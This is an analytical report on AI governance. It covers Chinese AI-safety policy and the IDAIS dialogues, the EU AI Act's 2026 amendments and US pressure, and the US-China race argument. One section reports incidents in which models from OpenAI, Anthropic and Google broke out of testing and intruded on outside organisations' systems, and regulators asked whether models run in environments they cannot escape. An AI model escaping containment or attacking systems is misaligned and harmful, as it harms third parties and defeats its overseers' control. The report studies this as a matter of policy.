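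If the dialogues changed Beijing's position, Chinese official texts should contain something after October 2023 that they did not contain before.

| Date | Text or event | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | China will "actively participate in global governance of AI" |
| 2021 | Ethical norms published by the science ministry | AI should be "always under human control" |
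| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Human control again, and opposition to blocs that obstruct other countries' AI |
| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang at Davos | "Red lines" that AI must not cross |
| July 2024 | Communist Party decision on reform | An "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| April 2025 | Study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
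| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | More attention to loss of control than in the 2024 version |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI-specific "loss of control" |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Concern that AI's self-improvement may outrun human control |

China's science ministry published a demand for human control of AI two years before the Ditchley Park meeting, and the foreign ministry had issued the Global AI Governance Initiative by 20 October 2023, eleven days before the scientists met. The premier also spoke of red lines two months before IDAIS proposed its own list in Beijing, so the IDAIS statement did not introduce the phrase to the Chinese leadership.

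Foreign influence may still have played a part earlier, since concern about catastrophic risk had spread from the late 2010s among Chinese technical experts, who took part in an international field. But the dialogues themselves can be credited only with what came later.

Later statements were more specific. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" runs through years of Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is a different term. Xi had used it in January 2026 at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Xi's July speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), contains his first known use of the term for AI in particular, and he was speaking in public.

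Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by human control as Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal treated human control as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. That is a broader concern than the fear that a model will pursue its own aims.

The Party decision of July 2024 is ambiguous for a similar reason. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the promised system could supervise either, and official texts support both readings. The decision listed the system alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests a concern with serious public dangers, but the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official later wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on "frontier safety technology".

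The frameworks, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, are more technical. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. In the same chapter, it calls innovation and development the first priority.

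### From a foreign idea to a Chinese association

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the most detailed account of how the dialogues contributed to a government decision. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China presents the association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

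Four people feature most in their account, and all four signed IDAIS statements:

- Andrew Yao provides scientific authority. Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024, and that July Yao told a Shanghai conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated."
- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the expert body behind the 2021 norm on human control.
- Fu Ying knows the foreign ministry from the inside and became the association's public champion.
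- Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

Chinese scientists signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023 and the Ditchley Park statement that October. Days later a Chinese delegation attended the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues found that the new British and American AI safety institutes made some Chinese experts want a Chinese one. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Ditchley Park statement, raised the idea on a panel, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it.

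The Party decision followed in July, and some experts took it as a sign of support. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites already claiming the role. In September the Venice participants urged states to encourage AI safety institutes (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)). That month Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one the Chinese association eventually took. The association appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the event.

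The association's founding document reflects the dialogues. Its English version calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Beijing dialogue was about red lines, and the Venice agenda included early warning thresholds. The same sentence in the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems, without the thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

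Chinese participants also brought ideas to these dialogues. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that called AI safety a global public good. The Western scientists in Venice then signed a statement built on the same phrase. The Chinese government used similar language in July 2025, but Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI itself, rather than AI safety, as the public good.

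The evidence of the dialogues' influence is therefore good up to the level of the association, but much weaker above it. Singer and colleagues think that the Politburo session of April 2025 may reflect the influence of the association's members, because its official summary called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, did not sign any of the first three IDAIS statements. He does share the signatories' concern. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, he warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, a worry that also appears in the 2026 framework. The leadership evidently hears such warnings from more than one group of scientists. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of China's academic debate on AI governance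 seems to have little effect on policy.

### Why the government backed it

Singer and colleagues concluded that the state probably supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The association's design supports this conclusion. It is made up of eight existing institutions, and in 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website was only in English.

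China also had a specific reason to set up an AI safety institute, since not having one partly kept it out of the technical work of an international network of such institutes. Ten governments, including the EU, formed the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Individual Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that observers could not tell whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had been slow to name an institute.

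China's wish for diplomatic standing can explain why the government agreed to have an institute, but not why the association's founding document mentions existential risk. France and India announced equivalents a month earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control, and China could have gained a seat with an equally cautious text. The most likely reason for the mention is that Yao, Xue and their colleagues were the people available to build the association and cared about the subject, and they shaped much of what it set out to discuss.

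China's concern for its international standing also partly explains what Xi said in 2026. At the Shanghai conference, he told other countries that no single state should dominate AI (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged. Now that these models are close to the frontier, she thinks China must engage with other countries' worries if it wants to claim global leadership.

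A second explanation is the Party's concern for control and stability at home. China introduced binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2021 and 2023, mainly to keep AI from disrupting the Party's management of information. A government with this concern does not need foreign scientists to persuade it that uncontrolled AI is undesirable. The explanation also fits Beijing's choices among the scientists' proposals. Beijing adopted monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which extend the state's existing powers, but not the ban on developing whole classes of AI, which would have restrained its own industry.

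A third explanation is advances in AI itself. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the stated reason for the 2025 framework update was AI breakthroughs "beyond expectation". In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers could have exploited it. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits the model with putting AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing. Chinese authorities regarded closed American models like Mythos as a danger to national security, and the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security (*China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control*, 2026). Foreigners therefore also influenced Beijing by building technology that alarmed it.

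A wish to soften American technology restrictions is the least well supported of the common explanations for Beijing's position. People in Shanghai argued to Asia Society visitors that limits on computing power undermine safety because they leave Chinese laboratories with less capacity for testing. This argument is convenient for China and may also be true. But a wish to soften restrictions cannot explain the 2021 norm on human control, which predates the main American controls on AI chips, and it doesn't fit well with the regulator's domestic technical work. It could well explain the tone of some conversations with Americans.

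Any of these explanations would account for Beijing saying something about AI safety after 2023, but none accounts for the references to red lines and existential risk, or for a body modelled on Britain's. The four main figures had been discussing those things with foreigners, so it is reasonable to credit the dialogues with supplying the terms and the model. It is much harder to argue that, without the meetings, Xi would have kept silent about loss of control in 2026.

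### Suspicion on both sides

Many in China suspect that Western talk of AI safety is partly a way to hold the country back. Chinese officials tend to express this indirectly. The Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control of AI, but it also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as barriers created through coercive measures. American policy fed this suspicion. In March 2025, a month after the association's launch, the US government put one of its eight members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology.

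The sharpest disagreement is over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of them, so strict limits would hurt China more than its American rivals. Bengio has warned that releasing very powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu Ying answered him in an article on the association's launch, where she accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Xi repeated China's commitment to open AI in his 2026 speech.

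Yao and Zhang nevertheless joined Bengio in signing the London statement, which called delayed release particularly important for open models because nobody can recall them once they are released. Delayed release could burden Chinese companies, so the two men's support for it is evidence against the view that Chinese participants attend only to repeat official positions. However, they can sign such statements only as long as the state tolerates it. The state supervises their institutions, and Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials.

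Western sceptics think China talks about safety for show or to learn what others are doing. One specialist told Axios that Beijing had used official talks under Biden primarily "to gather information about the United States" (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). China had often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge, and the specialist suggested judging future talks by whether engineers attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong safety commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

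These complaints are about governments, and the scientists' meetings would easily pass the test about expertise. It is harder to tell from attendance lists whether the meetings are for show. A government that is only performing should avoid real sacrifices, so the best evidence is what Chinese regulators and companies did next. The suspicion has not stopped official contact. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety.

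### Rules, tests and company practice

No binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to observe the red lines the scientists proposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the 2025 framework is not a regulatory document, though it may preview future standards. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. Regulators issued a binding rule on AI companions, in force since July 2026, but it addresses issues such as emotional dependence and the protection of minors (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Lu called the requirements on the underlying models modest.

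Stricter rules may follow. In his speech, Xi called for new AI laws, technical monitoring and emergency response mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects this to mean more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but the government has not adopted one.

State testing has changed more than the law has. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, AI Safety in China reported. These additions are close to the subjects of the Beijing and Shanghai statements. The academy, a think tank under the industry ministry and a member of the association, had tested 15 Chinese models the previous summer. It found serious risks in some, but published most of the results without naming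 the models (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Another state-affiliated think tank, however, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

Company pledges are the clearest case of a foreign practice entering China. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, two months after its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. In December an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry released a Chinese version of the pledges, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed it.

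In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek was missing from the domestic pledges when the association renewed them in July 2025. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted that month's IDAIS meeting, went further. It published a framework for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

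By autumn 2026 some companies were behaving more cautiously. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* record a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and restrictions on using the Kimi models for cyberattacks. A few months earlier, the London participants had recommended delayed release and access controls for models with advanced hacking abilities, and senior people at Zhipu and ByteDance had signed previous IDAIS statements. But Anthropic had already restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and Chinese companies watch their American competitors closely. They also had to satisfy their own regulators. The Asia Society reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, which suggests they would respond to a regulator sooner than to a scientific statement.

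Concordia AI's tests of the models themselves gave less encouraging results. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

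## Did American pressure change European AI law?

Unlike the foreign scientists, who had little to offer Beijing except arguments, the American government could threaten Brussels with tariffs. It wanted weaker AI rules, and from early 2025 it attacked European technology law in speeches, letters and trade talks. In July 2026 the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, mainly rules that European companies also disliked. The rules that most affect American AI developers took effect on time.

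### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The high-risk rules cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, AI used in law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for products. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The European Commission could not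 enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Developers who don't follow it must still obey the law and may face closer scrutiny. The Commission's AI Office, which also supervises the developers, organised the drafting from September 2024. Four working groups chaired by experts took comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

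### What Washington asked for

Vice President JD Vance opened the campaign at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and that doing so would be "a terrible mistake" for the Europeans themselves, CBS News reported. Vance thus combined Putnam's two kinds of reverberation, hinting at penalties while also trying to persuade. He criticised the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and the EU's privacy law. But Duball pointed out in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* that he never mentioned the AI Act.

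President Trump made the threat explicit later that month. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025) promised tariffs against foreign taxes, fines and regulations that discriminated against American companies. It told officials to consider reopening investigations into six countries' digital services taxes and to examine whether European rules on content undermined free speech. It also ordered a procedure for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them, but it did not mention AI either.

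The first known American demand about the AI Act itself came in the spring, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the whole Act unless Europe dealt with the American complaints. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, but the details come from anonymous sources.

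The two sides then reached a political agreement on trade on 27 July 2025 and published the terms on 21 August. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. Brussels Signal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that a dispute over digital rules had helped delay the text. American negotiators wanted to treat those rules as trade barriers, and the Europeans wanted to leave them out.

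The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which sets out the result of the negotiations, does not mention the AI Act. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific promises under that heading concerned fees for using telecoms networks and customs duties on electronic transmissions. American negotiators were evidently able to get other European laws into the text, since the EU promised to work on American concerns about its laws on deforestation, carbon emissions from imports, and companies' duties to report on and prevent harm in their supply chains.

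When asked what the deal meant for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission answered "Nothing" (*Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement*). That answer did not mention the AI Act by name, and Brussels Signal thought the phrase about digital barriers left room to challenge the Act later. Within a week of the joint statement, Trump threatened to retaliate against countries with digital taxes or rules he disliked. A Commission spokesperson replied that Europe had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

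In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the AI Act. A senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act and other digital laws, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). This is the best public evidence that American views reached the people drafting the amendments, but it is weak. Many outlets repeated the story, but Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, traced it to one draft document and one interview. "Engaging" could also mean either negotiating over the text or just telling the Americans what was in it.

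The Americans soon returned to the issue of online speech. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States. European legislators spent the first half of 2026 negotiating the amendments to the AI Act, and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

### The Europeans who wanted relief

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, called for lighter European rules before Trump was elected. In a September 2024 report on competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, he argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, and that its many overlapping digital laws held back its own companies. A year later he proposed pausing the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

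European leaders were already using similar language when Vance spoke in Paris. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised at the same summit that "we will simplify" and said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, pledged to cut red tape and raise €200 billion for AI. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, noticed that she spoke of rules or regulations only once. Vance's speech can't have inspired plans that the Europeans had brought with them. Birchard also found that the Chinese company DeepSeek, by building a competitive model cheaply, had encouraged Europeans to think they could catch up too.

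In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, the French and German governments asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) described complaints from industries as different as banking and energy.

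There was also a practical problem, because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for the high-risk rules. The rules are general, and companies need the standards to know what counts as, say, adequate human oversight. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the need for standards and guidelines as one reason for the postponement. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, at one point opposed a delay but insisted that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

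In March 2025, some of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to object to the latest draft of the code. The draft made it voluntary for developers of the most advanced models to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said had never been the intention of the agreement (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025)). Fortune (2025) reported that the negotiators blamed both lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, a German think tank, told Birchard she worried that hostility to regulation might lead Europe to keep its laws but not implement them seriously.

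### Which rules gave way

The general-purpose rules fall on a small number of large developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect a much wider group, including European manufacturers, banks and employers. If American pressure had been decisive, we would expect the EU to have relaxed the general-purpose rules first, but it did not.

| Part of the Act | Who bears most of the burden | Original start | After the 2026 amendments |
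|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | A few large developers, mostly American | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No delay |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Software companies, employers, banks and public bodies | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Manufacturers | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Banned practices | Anyone who sells or uses such systems | February 2025 | Two more bans, from December 2026 |

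The amending law came from a wider simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators made the final text firmer in some respects. They replaced that mechanism with fixed dates and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban on non-consensual images covers a practice that had caused an outcry early in 2026, when Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people.

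The amendments also enlarged the AI Office's role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. The Office now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of those belong to American companies, which may find one regulator in Brussels easier to deal with than many national ones. But a government trying to please Washington would have been unlikely to give the Commission more authority over American companies. Companies also got some relief, such as wider permission to use personal data to detect bias, though The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against mistaking the law for a broad pause.

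Critics thought the drafters had weakened the code of practice, which the dates when rules took effect would not show. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, described a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, argued that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to dilute the text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

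The American government's letter probably did not cause the change that the negotiators denounced, because they wrote in March and Bloomberg dated the letter to the few weeks before its report of 29 April. Company lobbying fits the timing better, though Vance's speech and Trump's tariff threats also came before their complaint. The letter may have helped delay the code, whose final version was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*, the code had met intense lobbying and criticism from several sides as well as the American objection.

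American companies did not all want what their government wanted. The Mission's letter opposed the code as drafted, but Kroet reported in another article that an EU official said in May 2025 that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to it because of Trump. Most of the leading developers later signed, although Meta refused. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google still complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, but found the final version closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. The companies seem to have got more by taking part than the US government did by telling the EU to stop.

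The code also cannot repeal the Act. In August 2026 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still listed threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

### The first cases against American developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of annual sales. The EU also pointed to possible bans, AFP reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

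A series of security incidents involving American AI models, and the way some American executives responded, made it harder for Washington to argue that European safety rules were an attack on American industry. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The incidents also changed what some American executives were asking for. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea.

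OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

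Scientists also had a formal role in this. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel's chair, who advises Brussels in an official role, is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-led the report for the Chinese regulator's internet forum as a foreign contributor.

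In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it does investigate, the companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them.

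Opening an inquiry is much easier for the Commission than imposing a fine, which Washington might answer with tariffs. The inquiries therefore show that American pressure has not stopped the Commission from using its powers, but they do not yet show that it will use them fully. If the Commission drops the cases, it can cite the research exemption as a credible legal reason, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the threat of tariffs also influenced the decision.

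### Backlash and technological independence

American pressure gave supporters of strict rules a new argument. The negotiators began their letter of March 2025 by arguing that the "current geopolitical situation" made it more important than ever for the EU to stand firm on fundamental rights and democracy. Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, told Birchard that Europe could answer a trade war with tariffs, market restrictions or exclusion from public contracts. After the American letter became public, the European Commission insisted that it would not back down on the code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

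A backlash against American pressure may have helped to protect the general-purpose rules. Once it was public that the Americans had asked Brussels to suspend the Act, delaying the rules on American models would have looked like surrender. But the Commission was keeping to a timetable it had set before Trump took office, so it would probably have made the same decision without a backlash. The summer's breaches explain its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic better than resentment of Washington does. Nothing in the amended Act is clearly stricter because of American threats.

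Calls for technological independence grew louder, but not everyone making them wanted strict rules. France and Germany asked for their 12-month delay at a summit in Berlin devoted to digital sovereignty. They reasoned that Europe needs strong AI companies of its own to depend less on American ones, and that those companies need lighter rules. A person who wants independence could also conclude that Europe should enforce its laws strictly against foreign companies. Independence is also a long way off. In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

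The threats may also have weakened Washington's bargaining position by undermining trust, on which, in Schoppa's account, coercion partly depends. Niclas Poitiers of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told Euronews that the trade deal was not legally binding and that Trump might reopen it. A European official who expects new demands after every concession has less reason to make one, and Trump's threat over digital rules only days after the joint statement probably reinforced that expectation.

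### Was Washington the cause or the cover?

Several events suggest that American pressure worked. In early July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. In November, after the trade deal and more threats, the Commission proposed one. That spring, the US Mission had asked for a suspension. The official who spoke of "engaging" with Washington linked those contacts to the amendments. In February, Birchard had reported that avoiding a trade war was the top priority in Brussels, and that some people there privately thought leniency towards American technology companies might help.

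The timing is equally consistent with other explanations. Between July and November the Commission also heard from the European chief executives and Draghi, and the standards were still not ready. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) cited both pressure from the American government and technology companies and Europe's wish to compete with the United States and China. The missing standards best explain which rules were delayed, because the high-risk rules depended on them, while developers of general-purpose models already had a code to follow.

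Washington may have had some influence even though the general-purpose rules survived. American companies also sell hiring software and other high-risk systems, so they gained from the delay. Washington may have cared more about platform rules and digital taxes than about AI. A government under pressure will often yield where doing so also helps its own companies. American pressure may therefore have strengthened the Europeans who wanted a delay, perhaps enough to bring the proposal forward or make the delay longer, but the evidence contradicts the claim that Washington dictated the result.

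The opposite theory, that Brussels used Washington as cover, doesn't quite fit, because European officials told their public that the Americans had nothing to do with the delay. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said that digital laws had stayed out of the trade talks. European leaders would have lost support if they had been seen to obey Trump, so they justified the delay by citing competitiveness and missing standards. The Commission therefore had reason to hide any American pressure, unlike Schmidt at Bonn, who had pretended to be pushed into a policy he wanted, or the Japanese trade officials who could tell shopkeepers that American demands couldn't be helped.

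Brussels could, however, use the simplification package in its dealings with Washington. It did something similar in the trade deal, where it promised the Americans more flexibility in applying the EU's carbon levy on imports, then explained to Europeans that it was already working on this as part of its own simplification plans. The official's remark about engaging with Washington suggests that Brussels may have done the same with the AI Act, presenting changes it wanted anyway as a response to American concerns. This would explain both the denials in Brussels and the talks with Washington, though it remains an inference.

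The most likely account is that European companies and governments supplied most of the pressure for delay, late standards gave the Commission a justification, and American threats made the arguments for delay slightly more persuasive. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and Washington and European industry still ask for another delay, the Commission will not be able to justify it by citing missing standards.

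## How has competition with China shaped Washington's debate on AI risk?

China affects Washington's debate on AI without asking for anything, unlike the Trump administration, which told Brussels what it wanted and threatened tariffs. Many Americans believe that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if the United States restrained its own, and this belief helps opponents of regulation whatever Beijing says about American law.

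In the invented legislature, the existence of a rival is enough to defeat limits on AI, even though the rival has not lobbied anyone. Opponents only have to keep the 35 conditional members convinced that China is close behind and will not stop. Supporters can reply that limits would only slightly reduce the American lead, that the lead matters less than it seems, or that China restrains its own companies too.

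### Who argues that limits would help China

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and deal with safety afterwards. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disagrees with this argument but documents in detail who has made it.

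Technology companies made a similar argument well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators that AI could gravely threaten national security within two or three years, but that a pause would hand American power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

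| Proposal or rule | Who cited the race against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in AI development, 2023 | Amodei, in Senate testimony | No pause |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | President Trump, January 2025 | Trump revoked it |
| State AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Republicans in Congress | The House voted to block them for ten years, but the Senate refused |
| Freezes on building data centres, 2026 | Republicans in Congress and investors | Some communities adopted them, but Congress did not |

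The argument that regulation would help China faced its biggest test in the fight over state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. In May Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. That month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose the race with China.

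The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July by 99 votes to 1. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, led the opposition to the ban, but had told a hearing in May that "we want to win against China". Nearly everyone in the debate accepted that America was in a race with China, but they disagreed about whether state laws would cause it to lose.

### Would limits cost America the lead?

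Abiri argues that the race argument works only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes the first with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to the rapid spread of knowledge through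 open models, falling costs and researchers who change jobs.

The figures exaggerate how far China caught up, because the gap on any test shrinks as both sides approach full marks. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the American leaders. If China can match an American advance within months, a lead gained by skipping safety tests is worth little. But Abiri's opponents can use the same evidence to argue that the United States could lose first place during a short pause.

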